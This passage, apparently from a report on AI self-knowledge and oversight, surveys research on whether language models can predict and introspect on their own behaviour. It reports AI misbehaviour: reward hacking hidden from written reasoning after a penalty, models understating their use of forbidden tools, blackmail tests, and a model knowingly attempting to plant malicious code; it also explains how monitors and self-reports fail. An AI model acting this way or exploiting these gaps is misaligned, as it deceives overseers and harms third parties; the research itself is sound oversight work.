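The results also had clear limits. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points over other models. Models couldn't predict properties that depend on a long reply, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. The training also didn't consistently help on tests of self-knowledge that were less similar to the training task. These limits matter because overseeing the marketplace requires predicting how often an agent will break a rule, rather than simple properties such as the second character of a reply.

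### Nine tests of behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested predictions of this more useful kind. They used twelve model entries from six labs: six small or medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, with and without reasoning. Seven of the nine evaluations covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, giving up a correct answer when a user objects, choosing wrong answers to gain points, using forbidden tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and extreme acts such as blackmail. The other two used a simulated airline help desk to measure how often the agent broke the airline's rules and how often it handed the customer to a person.

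Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test of whether a model gives up correct answers, each condition is a school or university subject, and the model's rate is how often it abandons a right answer in that subject. Blandfort and Pawar compared the predicted rates with the actual ones and gave a score of zero to any prediction that never varied.

| What the predictor had | Whom the question was about | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
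|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's results on other conditions | The model itself | 0.19 |
| The same results, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | The model under test | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each answering about itself | 0.35 |
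| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody | 0.53 |

Plain self-reports were almost useless for predicting a model's behaviour. Showing models the exact test items helped, but it helped just as much when the question was about AI agents in general, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did.

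When models answered about themselves with the test items in view, their answers correlated hardly more with their own behaviour (0.27) than with that of other models (0.25). If they were drawing on self-knowledge, their answers should have fit their own behaviour better. This comparison is needed because a model asked about "AI agents in general" might imagine what it would do itself, in which case equal scores on the general questions and those about itself wouldn't show a lack of self-knowledge.

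The results are more encouraging when there is a measured record of past behaviour. Models predicted their behaviour better after seeing their own results on other conditions, though Claude Sonnet 4 did better still with the same information. Claude might just be better at interpreting data than the smaller models, so Blandfort and Pawar also had each of the six smaller models read its own results and those of the other five. The average correlation was 0.24 for a model's own results and 0.25 for another's, so the record was about as useful to other models as to the model that had produced it.

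### How much was there to know?

A low correlation can also come from noisy measurements. Rates measured on only 20 questions are imprecise, so even a perfect predictor would score below 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, for each model on each evaluation. They simulated repeated measurements and took the square root of the correlation between them. If repeats correlate at 0.81, for example, the ceiling is 0.9, and a prediction that scores 0.45 reaches half the ceiling.

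They dropped results with a ceiling below about 0.71. In the rest, the median self-prediction based on the exact items reached 27 per cent of its ceiling, compared with 69 per cent for predictions from other models' behaviour. Noise therefore can't be the main reason self-predictions were weak.

Self-knowledge would also be hard to detect if all models behaved alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of a model's reliably measured variation that is specific to it as

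1 − (r ÷ c)²,

where r is the correlation with other models' behaviour and c is the noise ceiling. With r at 0.6 and c at 0.9, for example, the share would be 56 per cent. For factual knowledge it was only about 4 per cent, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. Poor self-prediction there means little.

The share was about 97 per cent for breaking the airline's rules, but self-predictions had a correlation of only 0.11. However, the models saw only the start of each conversation, and it is hard to predict how a long exchange will go. The test of demographic bias is fairer, because models differed a lot and saw everything that defined each condition. Even there, the correlation was 0.26 whether the question was about the model itself or about AI agents in general.

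The study doesn't rule out self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar removed what other models' behaviour could predict, self-predictions based on the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with actual behaviour. This may partly reflect self-knowledge, or it may only show that a model can learn something from reading the items that the average of other models doesn't capture.

### A bias in the model's favour

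The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they rated themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is bad, models given only a description put their own rate an average of 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they put themselves above AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is less secure than the claims they fixed beforehand, but the pattern is clear. When asked about forbidden tools, every model gave the same denial for every condition. The models that did use such tools underestimated their rate by an average of 42 points.

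The wording of the question may partly explain the denials. A model asked "Would you do this?" may state a principle, whereas one asked "How many AI agents would do this?" may give an estimate. When Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the question for the six smaller models, the share of answers that were exactly zero fell from 72 to 49 per cent. Describing the behaviour more explicitly could make the denial worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite estimated that it would choose a wrong answer for extra points 75 per cent of the time on average, but its estimate fell to zero when it was told in the question that the test measured this behaviour.

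Given only descriptions, models did better when asked which of two situations would be more likely to make them misbehave, with an average correlation of 0.22.

Asking models broad questions about their character has a similar problem. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of traits, such as "emotional" and "logical". The closed-source models described themselves coherently, and the fictional characters that best matched their ratings included the android Data from *Star Trek*. But Prama and colleagues point out that a model that invents facts is not as precise as it claims, and they advise against treating the ratings as neutral measurements.

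### Do stronger models know themselves better?

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear sign that frontier models describe themselves better than smaller models do. The correlation for plain self-reports was only 0.02 higher for the three frontier models (margin of error −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement is still possible. When the frontier models made predictions from the exact test items, they scored 0.36, against 0.32 for the smaller models, but asking about AI agents in general worked equally well. Where reasoning helped, it improved a model's predictions about other models as well as about itself, so it probably made the models better at working out how assistants behave.

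This comparison used only the four evaluations with short text exchanges, because some frontier models misbehaved too rarely on the others. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, for example, never took the harmful action in the blackmail test and its companion scenarios, in 20 attempts at each of 24 conditions, so there were no differences to rank. The models may also have recognised the tests, in which case they could behave differently in real use.

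### Training a model on its own record

If models lack self-knowledge, a developer could try to teach it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. But the same weights produce both the model's behaviour and its description, so training the description can change the behaviour. Suppose the marketplace trains the refund agent to report that it refers 82 per cent of conflicting cases. After the training, it might refer only 70 per cent. Training it again on the new figure could change the behaviour again. The description becomes accurate only if these changes get small enough.

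Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own habits can change those habits. They trained four models on how each one answered yes-or-no questions, and measured how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when the endorsing answer was "yes" than when it was "no". Training shifted this figure by an average of 27 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B, so the trained model partly described itself as it was before training. The shift was only about 5 points for Gemma and 4 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

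Training can also make a model look more self-aware by making it behave more like other models. After training, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports on demographic bias and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But predictions of Gemma's behaviour from other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.12, because Gemma now behaved more like them. The remaining gain of about 0.29 seems to be specific to Gemma. Gains of this kind didn't carry over reliably to the other evaluations.

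### How can both studies be right?

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model could predict its reply to a single prompt, and Blandfort and Pawar extended the question to how its behaviour varies across many situations. To see whether the first ability leads to the second, Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four newer models and then asked those models for both kinds of prediction.

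| Model | Accuracy on single replies, before and after training | Correlation of plain self-report with behaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The training worked, as it had for Binder and colleagues, but it barely affected the models' knowledge of their general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model asked about one reply can use much of the same computation that would produce the reply. But no single computation contains the rate at which the model breaks a rule across hundreds of conversations, so training can at most teach it that rate as a fact, like the population of a city.

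This explanation is plausible but untested, and one result doesn't fit it easily. A model that can predict its reply to each test item should be able to work out its rate by averaging those predictions. Yet predictions made this way, from the exact items, didn't improve consistently after training either. They improved slightly for Llama but got worse for Gemma and DeepSeek.

### When stated values do predict behaviour

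Some studies have found that what models say about their values or preferences predicts what they do in particular settings. Blandfort and Pawar cite several, including work by Slama and colleagues, Chiu and colleagues, and Mazeika and colleagues. These findings don't contradict Blandfort and Pawar's own, because a prediction can be correct even if it describes assistants in general. They object that this research doesn't compare the models' statements with predictions made without consulting the model. An overseer who only wants an accurate forecast for a typical model may not care whether the model is describing itself or assistants in general.

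However, a model's stated preferences can fail even to predict its behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences that models expressed in dedicated tests with their choices in three games where self-interest conflicts with the common good. In the tests, models without an assigned persona appeared to care more about others and the environment than their choices in the games suggested. Their choices in one game did help predict their choices in another.

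A model can also act against its own judgement of an action. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated replays of the situation, the model often said, if asked, that the attack would harm real people, but still carried it out when it resumed the task.

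### What should go in the record instead?

The refund agent's promise to resist threats should therefore not count as evidence for a propensity entry. If the marketplace can't test the agent under threats, Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that it should look for measurements from similar agents. If there are none, it could show the agent the exact situation and ask what a capable AI agent would do. The answer would probably be about as accurate as the agent's prediction of its own behaviour, and less flattering. Either way, the entry should be labelled as a forecast about agents of this kind.

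An alternative is to test the agent on invented scenarios, but these have to recreate whatever causes the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar had a language model write scenarios from a description of each situation, then measured how the models behaved in them. The results had an average correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour in the real tests. For the blackmail test and its companions, the correlation was 0.56, but it fell to 0.27 when the model writing the scenarios could see the original test material. That model then copied the format of an email inbox faithfully but usually left out the pressure that had led models to misbehave. For the refund agent, a realistic-looking invoice would matter less than a supplier whose threat gives the agent a reason to pay.

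## Do a model's self-reports reflect its internal processing?

According to the last entry in the refund agent's file, the agent "compared invoice numbers before amounts". Correct matches can't confirm this, since another procedure could have produced them. To check the entry, someone has to find out what happened inside the model and whether that caused the statement.

### Four criteria

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for deciding whether a model's self-report shows awareness of an internal state. "Awareness" is used here in a functional sense and does not imply consciousness.

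- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: the state causes the description, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the influence runs inside the model, not through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before it reports it, instead of merely putting the state into words.

Suppose the refund agent did compare invoice numbers first, but says so only because it was instructed to work in that order. The report is accurate, but the agent would have said the same if it had ignored the instructions, so the report isn't grounded and also fails the other two criteria.

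If the agent had instead read the order of steps from its own log, its report would be grounded but not internal. That would be good enough for many purposes, although the overseer could read the log directly.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Lindsey imagines researchers stimulating a model so that it is inclined to say "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about" and finishes with "love" because of that inclination. The answer is accurate, and an internal state caused it, but the model need not have recognised that state before saying the word.

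### How does concept injection work?

Researchers can test grounding by changing an internal state themselves and seeing whether the report changes. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Concept injection adds a known pattern to these numbers:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer just before it answers.
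2. Subtract the average activations for many other words. The remainder, v, represents "bread".
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. While the model processes the question and answers, replace the activations h at that layer with h + αv, where α is the strength of the injection.
5. Ask the same question without an injection to count false alarms.

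The prompt never mentions bread, so a model that names it must be drawing on the altered activations. The model must also first answer whether there is a thought at all, which takes an extra step because an inclination to say "bread" doesn't answer a yes-or-no question. Lindsey considers this indirect evidence for the fourth criterion, not proof.

Lindsey injected 50 randomly chosen words into several Claude models. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the released models falsely reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose usual answer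 is no.

Failures were far more common than successes. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Successful answers included details that nobody could verify, such as a claim that the thought felt "artificially placed". The model also relied on being told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

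At these rates, the lack of a report from a model is very weak evidence that nothing disturbed its processing. Suppose something disturbs the refund agent's processing in 100 of 10,000 claims, and the agent notices disturbances as often as Opus 4.1 noticed injections. It would report 20 and miss 80. A claim without a report would still have a 0.8 per cent chance of being affected, compared with 1 per cent before anyone asked the agent.

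A positive report could be much more informative, depending on the false alarm rate. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. At 3 per cent, the agent would raise 297 false alarms along with its 20 correct ones.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply, and the model then described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something, so tampering with them can lead it to claim an action it didn't choose.

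### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models using 821 concepts. They counted only coherent answers.

| Model | Detection rate at the best layer | Correct identification at the best layer | False alarms | Wrong guesses that were "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
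| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 | 21.3% |

The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, these guesses should have resembled it, for example "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. When the researchers placed the concept word in the model's previous reply, Qwen's identification of the concept rose by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detection rose by only up to 11.4, which suggests that the two rely on different mechanisms.

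Some of the detections may also come from a tendency to agree with strange questions. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even in one of the settings with the clearest effect, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time and agreed 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question, so this tendency doesn't explain the whole effect.

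*Latent Introspection* (2026) disputes the view that a model's detection of an injected concept carries no information about which concept it is. In its experiments, Qwen-32B had to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes about 3.2 bits of information (log₂ 9). The model's answers carried between 0.5 and 1.7 bits in all 24 conditions, whereas a signal showing only that something had been injected would carry none. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection makes related words more likely, so a model could pick the right word without recognising it as an injected thought. *Latent Introspection* claims only that the injected pattern persists and that later processing uses it to answer.

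An overseer therefore has more reason to believe a model's report that something is wrong than its explanation of the cause. If the refund agent reported interference with its work and named a supplier as the cause, the marketplace should investigate the interference without assuming that the supplier was involved.

### Internal changes or odd inputs?

Even when a model correctly reports that its activations were altered, it may not be detecting a change in its internal state. In Lindsey's design, the statements "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a correct answer can't show which one the model detected. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separates the two by adding trials in which the text is odd but the activations are unaltered. In these "gaslight" trials, the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed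 with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could only report an injection or no injection, but they also labelled many gaslight trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues added a third option, manipulation through the text, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Gemma 3 27B largely succeeded with two options but also failed with three.

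Singh and colleagues found a related problem in experiments where models learn to predict labels calculated from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the models could have succeeded without access to their internal states.

They also argue that passing the three-way test wouldn't be enough. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeded a threshold. Its reports might be accurate, grounded and internal, but nobody would say it was monitoring its own thoughts. They want evidence that a model represents its own states as such and uses that information elsewhere, for example to hedge an answer.

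A general alarm could be useful to the marketplace whether or not it counts as introspection. But the right repair depends on the source of the problem. If a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice and the agent reports that someone has tampered with its activations, investigators may examine the model instead of the invoice.

### Where do the reports come from?

Researchers have begun to trace the path from an injection to a report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined Gemma 3 27B and found features, which it calls gates, that push the model towards answering "No". Many weaker features respond to injected patterns and together suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they also made the model guess the concept, it was right 46 per cent of the time,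 compared with 58 per cent without the reset. Detection and identification therefore seem to be largely separate.

Models usually answer "No" partly because of their training. Before its later training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In a family of models with public checkpoints, the ability to distinguish the two cases first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training can also hide this ability. When the researchers removed Gemma's tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Adding one learned pattern to the model raised detection on new concepts by 75 percentage points without any false alarms. A model that answers "No" may therefore contain the relevant information but have learned not to report it.

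In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, or nowhere. Instead of answering a yes-or-no question, the model had to give the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't infer the answer from text it had already written.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without an injection |
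|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. The results are averages over six ways of labelling the positions. With one of these labellings, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of trials without an injection.

Zou and colleagues found that a small group of components, the gate heads, affects whether a model reports a change. One or two other components, the router heads, help select which position it reports. When the researchers made the router heads attend to a different position, the models most often reported that position instead. This is strong evidence of grounding, because changing a specific part of the process behind the report changed the report.

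The study also answers some of the criticism. Random patterns of the same size didn't produce correct reports, so the models weren't just detecting large numbers. The models also didn't reliably report a position when the researchers placed the concept word itself there without an injection. But an unexpected word is much less odd than an instruction to be obsessed, so Singh and colleagues' objection still stands. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in preliminary trials, which makes the accuracy figures higher than they would be for arbitrary concepts.

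### Information the model has but doesn't report

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, got a very different result with eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered the models' activations while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guessing (AUROC 0.5007). Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, detected the changes with 95.8 per cent accuracy in one model and 75.0 per cent in another. One model always gave the same verbal answer, but its stated confidence tended to be lower after a change (AUROC 0.647).

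These results are compatible with the successes in other studies because performance depends heavily on the set-up. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected patterns into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence had changed. The model was right 89.6 per cent of the time when they injected at the first layer, but only 37.7 per cent at a slightly later layer. Researchers can search for the layer that works best, but an overseer cannot control where a real fault occurs.

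Rubin and colleagues also compared the model's answers with a linear probe at different stages of training. Early on, the probe was 98.3 per cent accurate while the model's answers were still at chance. The probe could do better than chance even in a network with random weights. An injection evidently leaves an easily detected trace, so a model that can locate an injection may still be unable to explain how it chose an invoice.

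### Can a model report how it weighs a decision?

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested something closer to an explanation. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary customers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each customer had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, and chose the option with the higher score

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

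where w is the weight of an attribute and x its value, scaled to a common range. Suppose Macbeth has a weight of 80 for ceiling height and −40 for size, and the other three attributes are equal. A flat with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 52, and one with values of 0.4 and 0.1 scores 28, so Macbeth takes the first.

The models saw 50 choices by each customer but never the weights. Plunkett and colleagues used the models' later choices to estimate the weights they had learned, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighted each attribute. The models couldn't guess the answers using common sense because the weights were random, and they couldn't infer them from those choices because the choices weren't in the conversation.

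| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The further training used half of the customers, and the test used the other half. The training also improved reports about new customers whose preferences the models had never been trained on, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. But a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56 per cent of the variation in the weights, so individual reports could still be quite inaccurate.

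These models may have been recalling learned facts rather than observing their decisions. Training on Macbeth's choices could have taught a model that Macbeth likes high ceilings, as well as teaching it to choose them. The model could then recall that fact when asked, much as people can say that they prefer quiet flats without watching themselves choose one. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

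Whether a model observes its decision or recalls a stored fact about itself matters when something unusual affects the decision. If a hidden instruction in an advertisement made it choose the flat with the lowest ceiling, a model that was observing its decision might report the change, while a model recalling a stored fact would still report that ceiling height mattered most.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau looked for a physical link between decisions and reports. They trained Qwen3-32B on a similar task and saved it at several stages. At an early stage, its choices already correlated with the target weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. At a later stage, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report.

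The researchers then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair made similar choices, but only one reported accurately. The researchers measured how much each added component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between these two patterns of contributions was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, where 1 means the patterns are the same. This measure doesn't require anyone to judge what a report says, so it could in principle help with claims that nobody can check.

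It can't yet certify a single model, because the scores of the two groups overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose account is right but has a separate cause. A high score doesn't rule out that the model is relying on stored facts. The model could use the same stored preference to choose a flat and to describe the choice, so its report would be grounded in the preference even though it hadn't observed the decision.

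### Can the question change the state?

Asking a model to rate its own state on a scale can disturb that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters in 100 ten-turn conversations each. They trained probes to measure four states in the activations: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. After each turn, they asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9, such as how happy it was "right now", and left the question and answer out of the rest of the conversation.

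The question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with its reading after the user's real next message. A neutral question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much. The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question, and more strongly related to the state after it. Where there was a clear positive relationship, the earlier state explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in the ratings and the later state explained 13.6 per cent.

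When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations towards one end of a scale, the rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But a rating matched the probe for its own state better than the probes for the other states in only nine of the 32. Larger models did no better at reporting the earlier state.

The probes are imperfect, and the study didn't cover states such as confidence in an invoice match. Still, an operator who wants to know a model's state during a task should measure it before asking about it. If that is impossible, the record should include the exact question and when the operator asked it.

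### Is written reasoning a better report?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read this as a report on how the model reached its decision. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, the reasoning can help cause the answer, because the model reads what it has written as it continues. An overseer can still learn from this reasoning even though it doesn't meet Lindsey's internality criterion.

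Researchers have planted hints to test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out important causes of its answer. They ask the same question with and without a hint and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a note on an invoice reads "other clerks chose invoice 2291". If the note changes the refund agent's answer in 40 cases and the reasoning mentions it in 12 of them, the agent has disclosed the note's influence in 30 per cent of those cases. Turpin and colleagues in 2023, and Chen and colleagues in 2025 with newer reasoning models, found that models often left out hints that had changed their answers.

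Those experiments measured what models mentioned unprompted. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model that doesn't mention an influence might still be able to report it if asked. Ferrara cites work on an opposite case, the model DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning contained politically sensitive information that its final answers left out.

More recent evidence is somewhat encouraging. Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* cites work by OpenAI suggesting that larger models with longer reasoning are easier to monitor. But a monitor can predict an agent's behaviour from its reasoning even when the reasoning omits a cause of that behaviour. If the marketplace suspects that a note influenced a refund, it can test this without relying on the agent's account by deleting the note and running the claim again several times.

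### Reading the activations directly

An overseer with access to the model's activations could bypass its answers. A linear probe can work well, as in Ferrara's study, but it detects only the property it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more flexible method, which uses two modified copies of a model. The first turns an activation into a short English description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for matching the original activation as closely as possible.

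The usual score is

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on the mean. Three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that reconstructing an activation well from its description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description could still be false. A librarian asked for "the red book" may fetch the right one even if it is orange, as long as the librarian and the borrower use the phrase for the same book.

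*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) trained such pairs in an artificial setting where the truth was known. The pairs consistently developed private codes, in which the second copy relied on false wording from the first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start their training with ordinary summaries and penalise departures from that style, which keeps the descriptions readable but does not ensure that they are accurate.

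Šekrst and Geld prefer explanations that researchers can test by intervening. In an earlier study, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which suggests that the feature represented the state.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar checks. When a description indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit", they changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data. The method is useful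 for finding leads, even if a single description isn't reliable evidence.

Another check is to compare descriptions with known facts. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by people with nine native languages to test whether the descriptions contain information that the model can't or won't state when asked. The marketplace couldn't use either method on its rented agent, because the vendor controls the activations.

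### What can an overseer infer from an untested report?

If nobody has tested what caused a report, an overseer can infer only that this configuration of the agent gave that answer to that question. The report may still help the overseer decide where to look. If the agent says it ignored a currency symbol, for example, the overseer has good reason to check claims in other currencies. But a reassuring report is no reason to reduce review, because the agent may have failed to notice or mention a problem.

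The marketplace can test some self-reports about process without seeing inside the model. To check whether the agent gives priority to invoice numbers, a clerk could prepare 50 claims in which the number points to one invoice and the amount to another. If the agent follows the number in 48 of them, it probably gives priority to invoice numbers when the two conflict. The result wouldn't show whether the agent compared the number or the amount first.

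The clerk could also delete the invoice numbers from 20 claims and ask the agent how it chose. If it still says it compared invoice numbers, its account doesn't depend on what it did. If it changes its account, it may only have noticed that the numbers were missing. The test can therefore expose an ungrounded report but can't prove that a report is grounded.

Until somebody runs such tests, the entry should state its status:

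```json
{
  "about": "internal process",
  "claim": "compared invoice numbers before amounts",
  "supplied_by": "model",
  "question": "How did you choose this invoice?",
  "asked": "after the decision",
  "cause_tested": false
}
```

Software that decides which claims can skip review should ignore any entry marked this way, but an investigator looking into a wrong payment could still read it for ideas.

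## Can training make self-reports more faithful?

The marketplace can't rely on the refund agent's reports until somebody tests what causes them. The vendor could try to improve the reports through training, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and the model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. But if the grader can't tell a true report from a plausible false one, or if true reports lower the model's score, training may make the reports worse.

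### What happens when admissions cost points?

Models in training sometimes earn a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A coding model might write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Models often mention such plans in their written reasoning, so a developer may be tempted to penalise reasoning that mentions them.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, words connected with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but solutions with the typical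 features of a hack became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning left out rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

The model was taking more shortcuts and mentioning a smaller share of them in its reasoning, but a developer who counted only the words would have thought the penalty was working. Suppose we treat the 26 per cent as a simple count, so that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. The unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, and the mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

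Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though it comes from a single pair of runs. The reasoning still mentioned almost two-thirds of the hacks at the end, so a monitor could have learned a lot from it.

The refund agent's vendor could easily make the same mistake. If the vendor deducts points whenever the agent writes "I skipped the currency check", the agent can avoid the deduction by doing the check or, with less work, by leaving out the sentence.

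### A second answer, rewarded only for honesty

OpenAI's "confessions" remove the cost of admitting a fault. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The model answers a request, and the usual graders score the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A system message, which is an instruction from the operator instead of the user, asks for a confession.
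3. The model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, including implied ones. It assesses whether the answer followed each one and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
4. A separate grader scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered.
5. This score affects only the confession. An admission can't lower the reward for the answer, and an honest confession can't raise it.

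OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" after an 11-word sentence, which might satisfy a grader that is bad at counting. In its confession, the model reported that it had tried to meet the word counts and failed.

### How can 4.4 per cent and 74 per cent both be right?

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks that were designed to provoke misbehaviour and differed from the training tasks, and reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4 per cent. Its technical paper on the method also gives an average confession rate of about 74 per cent. The figures seem to conflict, since a 74 per cent confession rate would leave about 26 per cent of misbehaviour unconfessed.

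The explanation is that they are shares of different totals. The 4.4 per cent is the share of all runs in which the model misbehaved and didn't confess, and those runs include many in which it behaved well. The 74 per cent counts confessions only among runs with misbehaviour. Here are 1,000 invented runs that match both figures:

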